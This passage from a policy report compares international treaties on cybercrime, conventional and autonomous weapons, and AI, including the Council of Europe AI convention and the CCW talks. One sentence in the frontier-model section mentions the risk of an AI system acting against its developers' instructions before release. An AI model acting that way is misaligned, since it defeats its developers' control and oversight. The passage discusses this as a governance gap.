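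The Budapest Convention is broader than the UN treaty in one respect, because its duty to help with electronic evidence covers crimes of any severity. The UN text also lets a state refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The critics have a stronger point about membership, since an authoritarian government can join the UN treaty without an invitation, and a request from one such government to another may never be reviewed by an independent judge. But the same openness could bring in the countries where much cybercrime originates, and a wider membership helps if attacks move to non-members. Russia, China, Cambodia and Laos have signed the UN treaty.

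So far few states have agreed to be bound by the UN Cybercrime Convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States has not signed. India, which refused to join the Budapest Convention for two decades, signed in September. Nearly half of the signatories have also joined the Budapest Convention, according to the list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, so many governments evidently regard the two as compatible.

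The three states that have ratified, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have all rejected the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also excluded the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considers those articles contrary to sharia, its own law and its values. Azerbaijan limited some offences to cases of serious harm. Russia also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza.

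Talks on rules of procedure for the UN convention's conference of the parties ended without consensus in January 2026, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The main dispute was over the role of campaign groups and other outside organisations. Proposals still under discussion could restrict how long these groups keep observer status, when they may speak and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. The last restriction would make it hard for them to tell the conference that a government was misusing the treaty.

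A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol to add offences. Propp sees this as another opening for Russia to pursue control over online information. However, the conference cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has 60 parties, so adoption is not imminent.

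## Weapons: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and autonomous weapons

A weapons treaty commits governments to restraining their own armed forces, which is harder to accept than the cybercrime treaties' commitment to pursue criminals, because an enemy may not show the same restraint. The main framework convention in this field is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

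States adopted the CCW in October 1980, after years of argument over napalm and other weapons that American forces had used in Vietnam. It entered into force in December 1983. The convention itself contains no rules about particular weapons, which it leaves to protocols. But negotiators adopted the first three protocols along with it, and a state must accept at least two protocols to join. Members therefore had specific duties from the first day, unlike members of the ozone and climate conventions.

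| Protocol | Adopted | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | No weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Limits on landmines and booby traps |
| III | 1980 | No air-dropped incendiary weapons against targets among concentrations of civilians |
| IV | 1995 | No use or transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently |
| V | 2003 | Parties must clear unexploded munitions from land they control after fighting ends |

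Each state must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. The United States joined in 1995 with only Protocols I and II, and did not accept the ban on blinding lasers until 2009. The protocols' definitions also leave gaps. Protocol III covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it omits white phosphorus shells, which armies classify as smoke rounds although they cause severe burns. Campaigners have asked the parties for years to close this gap, but the parties decide by consensus and some object.

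The CCW has no inspectors to check compliance and no body that can rule on a breach. The amended mines protocol is slightly stronger, since it obliges parties to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians by breaking its rules. Its members also meet every year, but for "consultations and cooperation", according to the CCW's *Final document*, rather than to judge one another's compliance.

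### The ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew that similar devices could blind a soldier from a kilometre or more away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held expert meetings on it. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state company, displayed a portable laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs and advertised its ability to injure eyes. The same year, Human Rights Watch reported that the United States was developing several such weapons, including one that soldiers could mount on a rifle.

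The parties adopted Protocol IV in Vienna on 13 October 1995, nine years after the first proposal. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not making or owning them. It defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person's vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read at 200. The protocol does not cover soldiers blinded as a side effect of legitimate lasers, such as rangefinders or devices aimed at enemy optical equipment.

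Armies gave up little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead, and smoke blocks the beam. Officers also worried that cheap copies would reach other armies and terrorists, while the rangefinders and bomb guidance they valued stayed legal. The public was horrified at the idea of thousands of young people blinded for life, and veterans' groups campaigned against the weapons. The prototypes probably helped, because they showed delegates what they were banning before any army depended on it. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted weapon.

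At the Vienna conference, the same delegates also negotiated on landmines, which many of their armies relied on, during the same three weeks and under the same consensus rule, but they reached no agreement. The treaty's design therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results.

Protocol IV entered into force in July 1998 and had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. No army has been confirmed since 1998 to have used a laser designed to blind permanently. Armies do use weaker lasers, called dazzlers, that cause temporary glare. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of briefly blinding sailors. China disputed both accounts, and neither incident would clearly have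 breached the protocol.

States therefore seem to have complied, but this is weak evidence that the protocol changed their behaviour, because the Pentagon had renounced the weapon before the protocol existed. The protocol may have made the decision last, since lasers have become far cheaper and better and no government has publicly reopened the question. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former American defence official, argues that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Blinding lasers were an easy case on the first two criteria because they seemed horrible and had limited military use.

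### Landmines and cluster munitions

The mine talks resumed in Geneva and ended on 3 May 1996 with an amended Protocol II, which extended the rules to civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. At least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. These mines must also have a backup that disables them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Armies could still lay long-lived mines inside fenced and marked areas, and governments could put off the main new requirements for nine years.

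Many governments considered this far too weak. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The final negotiations, held in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States withdrew after failing to get exceptions, including one for Korea. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999, 29 months after Axworthy's invitation. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, but can ask for more time for clearance.

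The Mine Ban Treaty is a piecemeal treaty, with all its duties in the original text. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, recorded about 25 people killed or injured each day in 1999 by mines and other explosives left over from fighting, and about nine a day in 2013. By 2024 the figure had risen to 17. Most of the increase came from wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, where armed groups or the armies of states outside the treaty laid many of the mines.

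It is uncertain how much of the earlier fall the treaty caused, because several large wars had ended, aid for clearance had begun before 1997, and many early members had never relied on mines. The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence of the treaty's effect, since governments rarely destroy millions of usable weapons without a reason. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States stayed out of the treaty, but all five had joined the weaker amended Protocol II by 2005, which is the best argument for working by consensus. Russia has still laid mines across large areas of Ukraine.

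Cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, took a similar path. After the CCW's 2006 review conference refused to open negotiations on a ban, Norway began separate talks, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. It allows only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must be able to find a single target and disable itself. By the end of 2023 its parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, which held about 179 million submunitions. The convention also seems to have had some influence outside its membership. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production, citing weak orders and the political climate. Yet Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

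In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, blocked it because it would have given newer models legal approval. They could block it because the CCW works by consensus, the same rule that had led them to negotiate the 2008 treaty outside the CCW.

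### The withdrawals near Russia

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and by February 2026 all five had left. Each borders Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up mines, a cheap way of slowing an invasion, when Russia had not. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state already at war stays bound until the war ends. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several other members objected.

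These withdrawals show that the treaty constrained at least some members, since a government has no reason to leave a treaty that does not constrain it. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines and now has to replace them. The withdrawals also show that these members' commitment lasted only while the risk of war seemed low. More than 160 states remain members, but few of them face a stronger neighbour that uses mines. The blinding laser ban has never been tested in this way, because no army thinks it would lose a war for lack of blinding lasers.

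### Expert meetings on autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, so governments have mostly discussed AI in weapons under the CCW. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A few have existed for decades, such as Israel's Harpy drone from the 1990s, which circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal it recognises. The war in Ukraine has made autonomy far more useful, because each side jams the radio links that drone pilots depend on, and a drone that can finish an attack alone is much harder to stop.

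The CCW's members held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS (CCW, *Final report*, 2017). In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The group found it difficult to agree on more specific rules. According to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, both countries objected at one session even to references to human control. The 2021 review conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

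In November 2023 the parties went further and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign for a ban.

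The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report does not count a weapon as autonomous if its operator decides both the specific target and the time of the attack. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank is not autonomous, but a drone that searches a district for an hour and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank would be. Like the Budapest Convention's offences, this wording describes what happens rather than the technology used, so it should cover later kinds of AI.

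According to 日本時事新聞, the report recommends that states keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit each operation's scale, targets, duration and area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators' tendency to trust machines too readily. These recommendations are not binding, and "where feasible" leaves much to each army's judgment.

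In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft as capturing much of what the group had discussed. By November the ICRC was more critical, noting that the experts had agreed on general principles of existing law but not on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text.

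### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, which can make decisions by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views, which he published in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It held consultations in New York in May 2025, where Guterres repeated his call for binding rules by 2026, as the American broadcaster WZDM reported.

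On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution, so its position has hardened.

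The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a better guide, but according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign's count also includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

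### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November with three rival proposals for the expert group's next mandate. One came from the United States and another from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, had drafted the third.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
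|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An "instrument" of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since even the blinding laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force. But the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure shows that binding rules can also change quickly, and a voluntary text would do little to restrain an army that expected to gain by ignoring it. Russia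 argued that existing law already governs these weapons. According to JURIST, most participating governments replied that this law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Informal talks on the mandate continued behind closed doors. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text grew weaker overnight. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, then an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the reference to prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold supports a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, also told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries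 open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The result gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its first session is due to start on 1 March 2027. Thöni called this a significant achievement, and the group must now produce a complete text rather than just elements of one. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules as saying the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Yet the new mandate uses the same verb, "elaborate", as the 2021 mandate, and the group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028.

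### A treaty without the main producers

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. There are probably enough votes to do so. A treaty negotiated this way could bind its members within two or three years. It might also make arms companies and investors wary even in countries that didn't join, as seems to have happened with Textron.

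Autonomy is harder to ban than mines, however. Many armies want it, and the difference between a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that does not may be a software setting that outsiders cannot see. Inspectors could count a stockpile of mines, but to check a ban on autonomy they would have to read the code of every drone, and an army could change the code after they left.

The countries with the most advanced weapons would also probably stay out. When 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined since. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons and leave its neighbours' unregulated. Finland and Poland accepted the same imbalance when they joined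 the landmine ban in 2012, and gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

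## Artificial intelligence: the Council of Europe Framework Convention

While the talks on autonomous weapons continue, civilian uses of AI already have a treaty. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first binding treaty on AI between states, and its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not in force. Nobody can yet measure its effects, but the text shows that how much it would require depends mostly on choices it leaves to each government.

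### Principles, risks and remedies

The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition comes from the OECD and, like the offences in the Budapest Convention, is not tied to a particular technology.

The convention applies to the whole "lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement. Parties must adopt or maintain measures on human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, and reliability. On a seventh principle, safe innovation, the convention only invites governments to set up controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision.

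The main practical duty is in Article 16, which requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Each party must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The articles on remedies cover people harmed by an AI system. If a welfare office refuses a claim mainly because a program scored the claimant as a fraud risk, the government must ensure that the office documents the program and gives the claimant enough information to contest the decision. The claimant must also be able to complain to an authority. People dealing with a chatbot should normally be told that it is not human.

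Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will follow up on it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, but its recommendations are not binding. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention provides for no court, fines or inspections. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year, which the parties to the climate convention have failed to do in three decades.

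### Where states keep their discretion

Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty explains that existing measures can fulfil these duties as well as new ones. A government may rely on existing law, improve its enforcement, publish non-binding guidance or encourage industry to regulate itself. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best public evidence of what the drafters meant.

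| Article | What a party must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1(2) | Give effect to the convention through "appropriate" measures | Whether to pass laws, issue guidance or keep existing rules |
| 3(1)(b) | Address the risks from private companies' AI | Whether to apply the convention's duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures" |
| 3(2) | Nothing, where AI protects its national security | In practice, which activities those are |
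| 3(3) | Nothing, for research before release, unless testing could interfere with rights | When a system counts as "made available for use" |
| 3(4) | Nothing, for national defence | – |
| 12 | Promote reliability "as appropriate" | Whether to set quality and security requirements |
| 14 | Provide remedies for human rights violations | How, since the duty extends only to remedies its international obligations already require |
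| 15(2) | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI | When a notice is appropriate |
| 16 | Manage risks and assess the need for bans | Which method to use, which systems need testing and which uses are unacceptable |
| 26 | Have an independent body to oversee compliance | Whether to create one or use an existing one |

The duties are firmest for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits software. For other companies, each party must declare which of the two routes in Article 3(1)(b) it will take, and it may change its choice later. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) finds the two routes hard to tell apart, because even a state that applies the convention's duties to companies has wide freedom in how to do so.

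The convention excludes defence altogether, in wording that the drafters copied from the Council of Europe's founding statute. It exempts national security activities "with the understanding" that they respect international law, including human rights law. It covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake, but the government concerned will usually decide whether it is.

The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks power over some of the subject matter. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the articles already contain most of the exceptions a government might have wanted.

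### A state whose company trains a frontier model

Suppose a company in a member state is training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The research exclusion applies during training, so the government need not require anything of the company. The government must still, "as appropriate", share information with other parties about risks that emerge in research, and the convention encourages it to offer a supervised testing environment.

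The exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, for example if the company tests the model on real job applicants. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies if the company uses the finished model internally for months, to write its own software or run its own experiments, before selling it. The convention does not define "made available for use", and a government could plausibly decide either way. This gap matters because some risks of frontier models, such as theft of the model or a system acting against its developers' instructions, can arise before release.

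The convention applies once the company releases the model. According to the explanatory report, the design and development of a released system should in principle comply too, so the government could ask how the company had trained it.

The government's obligations then depend on its declaration. If it has chosen to apply the convention's duties to companies, it needs measures under which the company assesses and documents the model's risks, monitors them and, where appropriate, tests the model before release and after major changes. An independent body must oversee compliance. The convention does not specify which tests the company should run, who should check them or what result should stop a release. It has no licensing requirement, no threshold based on computing power and no deadline for reporting accidents.

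If the government has chosen "other appropriate measures", it could rely largely on the company's voluntary safety commitments, because the explanatory report lists voluntary measures among the options. It would still have to act, since the report also states that a party must do more than acknowledge the risks.

If the country's tax office then used the model to pick people for audits, the rules on remedies would apply in full, whichever route the government had chosen for companies. The convention would not cover the army's use of the model to plan operations.

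The convention also does not mention the dangers often associated with frontier models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A government could bring these under Article 16, because such a weapon threatens the right to life, but nothing clearly obliges it to. The explanatory report is more specific about human control. It suggests that AI systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override.

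A company selling the same model in the EU would face far more precise rules under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

### How the text became so open

The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019. Its December 2020 feasibility study proposed a framework convention as one option, partly for the reasons Abbott and his co-authors gave for nanotechnology and partly because rigid rules might hold back innovation.

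Early drafts were nonetheless more demanding than the final text. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that those of 2022 and early 2023 covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. They also gave individuals named rights, including a right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft contained neither feature.

The drafts do not show who wanted these changes, because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential. The fullest account is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank. It relies on seven interviews with people involved in or close to the process, as well as documents and press reports. Some interviewees were describing their own side's conduct, but the study's main points fit the text.

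The United States was an observer, yet it and the European Commission dominated the talks. American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for governments' own use of AI and for contractors working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to cover private companies only if a state opted in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them.

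The Commission instead wanted a treaty that covered companies unless a state opted out. But it and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting members from outside Europe than about a strict text. They could accept a looser text because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. The compromise was Article 3(1)(b). Hoxtell describes it as a victory for the opt-in approach, and at times as an exclusion of private companies. This goes a little too far, since every party must still address the risks that companies create and explain publicly how it will do so.

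On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. The United States wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that a country like China could not join without accepting limits on them. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and did not give the Commission a mandate to include it, so the Americans gave way.

Civil society groups lost most of these arguments. Governments kept them out of the drafting group, officially to save time and let delegates speak freely. The groups objected to the company clause and the security exclusion, and called for explicit bans on some uses of AI and for duties that began at the research stage. But they helped secure the risk assessments in Article 16 and the reference to human rights law in the security exclusion. Fewer company representatives attended after the July 2023 draft appeared, probably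 because it created no direct duties for companies.

CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, welcomed the final draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. The clause on companies was left loose largely to secure American participation. The United States now looks unlikely to ratify, but the clause still applies to every other member. The concession may still have been worth making if it keeps Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom involved, though none of them had ratified by October 2026 either.

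### Signatures and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Even if four more had followed within days, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

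The EU counts towards the five, but not towards the three member states, because it is not a member of the Council. It signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them has signed separately. The three must therefore come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The signatories from outside the Council are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

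A country that did not take part in negotiating the convention can join only after it is in force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the parties, although Hoxtell calls the convention open to any state. This rule applies to China, India and Russia, which took no part in the AI negotiations. India and Russia resented a similar procedure in the Budapest Convention.

Three signatories have so far explained how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to them, Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", and the EU will apply the duties through the AI Act. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission's proposal for ratification also specified how the EU should implement the convention. The decision under which the EU signed in 2024 had already named the AI Act and other existing EU law as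 the only means of implementing it.

The EU's ratification therefore changed little in European law, because the EU had already passed a stricter law. This is a clear selection effect. The convention might make it slightly harder for the EU to weaken the AI Act later, since the Act is now also how the EU meets a treaty obligation, but a much weaker law could probably satisfy the convention too.

The EU benefits more from some parts of the convention's design than from others. The AI Act, a form of product safety law, sorts systems into risk categories and imposes duties directly on the companies and public bodies that supply or use them. The convention has no such categories and binds only states. Stoyanova argues that the lack of categories makes the convention more abstract but does not necessarily weaken its duties, because states must still act in proportion to the risk and consistently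 with human rights law. This is a fair reading of the law, but it relies heavily on courts and on governments acting in good faith.

President Trump has revoked the Biden order on which American negotiators had based their position. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from December 2025, calls American ratification under his administration "highly unlikely" and warns that other states may follow Washington's lead. The United States was still listed as a signatory in October 2026. The Democrats' victory in the congressional elections does not make ratification much more likely, because the Senate can approve a treaty only if the president submits it.

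### HUDERIA: a method for assessing impacts

Article 16 requires risk management without prescribing a method. In November 2024, the committee that negotiated the convention published a voluntary method called HUDERIA, short for the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The committee developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. States that have not signed the convention can also use HUDERIA.

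The method has four main steps. If a city is considering software that flags children who may be at risk of neglect, for example, officials first look for risk factors in the software's purpose, how developers built it and the setting where social workers would use it. They use this analysis to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. They then consult the people the software might affect, such as parents, children's advocates and social workers.

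In the third step they examine each possible harm, such as wrongly investigating a poor family because the training data came mostly from poor districts. They judge how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. Finally they write a plan to avoid or reduce the harms and to give people a way to complain. They repeat the assessment as the software or its use changes.

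HUDERIA turns the convention's broad wording into questions that an official can answer. It could also make assessments more consistent across countries, although its flexibility means that two cities could judge the same software differently. Hoxtell reports that the Council tested it with members and observers, and that about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course in June 2025. These figures show interest, but not whether any public body changed or abandoned a system as a result. Funding for further training was uncertain.

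The negotiating committee's mandate ended in December 2025, and a successor was due to continue its work. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) reported that it had signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI.

### A floor to build on, or duties that already existed?

Supporters see the convention as a minimum that governments can build on. Parties may give people more protection than the text requires. They can amend their declarations to apply the convention's duties to companies, and the drafters expected governments that had not done so to develop their approach over time. The preamble also allows for "further instruments" on specific issues.

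The AI convention may also influence the European Court of Human Rights, which regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2008 case against Turkey, the Court held that it could draw on treaties the state concerned had not ratified. Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help the Court develop standards for AI. If so, the convention could affect European law even before it enters into force, though the Court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan.

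Sceptics can cite the explanatory report's statement that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. A government must already respect privacy, avoid discrimination and provide remedies when it uses AI, because the treaties it has joined make no exception for software. If it may also rely on its existing laws, it could ratify the AI convention and change almost nothing. Villalobos and Maas's worry about minimum duties also applies here.

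The sceptics are probably right about the EU. The convention would add more for a state with no AI rules: a process for managing risks, an independent body to oversee AI and a report that other governments can question. These duties are procedural, and their value would depend on whether anyone checks that they work. GPPi notes that the convention does not clearly define a mechanism for this and that the conference of the parties will have to design one. GPPi urges the EU to press for published reports and a review of each party's record. The tobacco convention's attempts at such a review suggest that governments may resist it.

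Adding to the convention will also be slow. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, as under the Budapest Convention, and the drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor changes. Larger changes would need a protocol. The AI convention sets no date for one and, unlike the biodiversity and tobacco conventions, names no subject for one. GPPi suggests that the conference could in time gain the power to adopt protocols. For now, the conference can only consider additions to the convention, and it will not exist until four more signatories ratify.

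## What separates the conventions that changed behaviour from those that did not

The AI convention has no record yet, but the other six regimes have run for between 21 and 43 years. The ozone treaties clearly changed what firms and governments did. The tobacco and cybercrime conventions changed many laws and probably some behaviour. The effects of the climate and biodiversity treaties are either small or unmeasured, and members of the weapons convention have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice.

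In the table, the years run from each convention's adoption or, for the Council of Europe's treaties, from the day they opened for signature.

| Regime | Years to first protocol | Years until it took effect | National discretion | Major states absent | Enforcement mechanism | Best estimate of effect | Response to new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2.5 | 3.8 | Low | None | Trade bans against non-members | Near-total phase-out of listed chemicals, partly due to the treaty | Tightens old limits quickly, adds chemicals slowly |
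| Climate | 5.6 | 12.8 | Medium under Kyoto, very high under Paris | United States; China had no Kyoto cap | Weak under Kyoto, none under Paris | Kyoto: 0–7% off capped countries' own emissions; Paris: unmeasured | New pledges every five years |
| Biodiversity | 7.7 | 11.3 | Very high | United States | None | New biosafety laws; no measured effect on trade | Non-binding decisions |
| Tobacco | 9.5 | 15.3 | Low on packaging, high on tax | United States, Indonesia | None | More smoking bans and picture warnings; perhaps slightly fewer young smokers | No agreement on e-cigarettes |
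| Cybercrime | 1.2 | 4.3 | Low on offences, high on safeguards | Russia, China, India | None | Similar laws in many countries; perhaps 12% fewer attacks of one type | General wording and guidance notes |
| Weapons | 0 | 3.1 | High, since states choose their protocols | Iran, North Korea | None | Blinding lasers unused, perhaps regardless of the treaty | 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons, no binding rule |
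| AI | – | – | Very high | China, India, Russia; United States signed only | None | Not in force by October 2026 | General definition |

The ozone regime had a short delay, little discretion, full membership and a penalty for staying out. No other regime has more than two of these features. But ozone was an easier problem than most, so its success alone can't show which of them mattered.

### Why some protocols came quickly

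The short delays mostly reflect work that negotiators had done before the convention. The weapons convention's first three protocols were ready on the same day as the convention. The first cybercrime protocol dealt with racist material, which European governments had already debated and left out of the main text to keep the United States in. Ozone negotiators had argued over CFC limits for years before they met in Vienna. The parties to the climate, biodiversity and tobacco conventions did most of the bargaining over their protocols afterwards. So did the parties to the 1979 air pollution convention, who took more than five and a half years to agree on their first emission limits.

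Ratification accounts for much of the remaining difference. Montreal and Kyoto could each take effect only once states responsible for a set share of the problem had ratified. Montreal required two-thirds of world CFC consumption and met the condition in 15 months. Kyoto required 55 per cent of the rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and that took almost seven years. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and the United States produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted. Russia produced another 17 per cent, so the remaining countries could not reach 55 per cent without it:

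100 − 36 − 17 = 47

Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for it to join the World Trade Organization.

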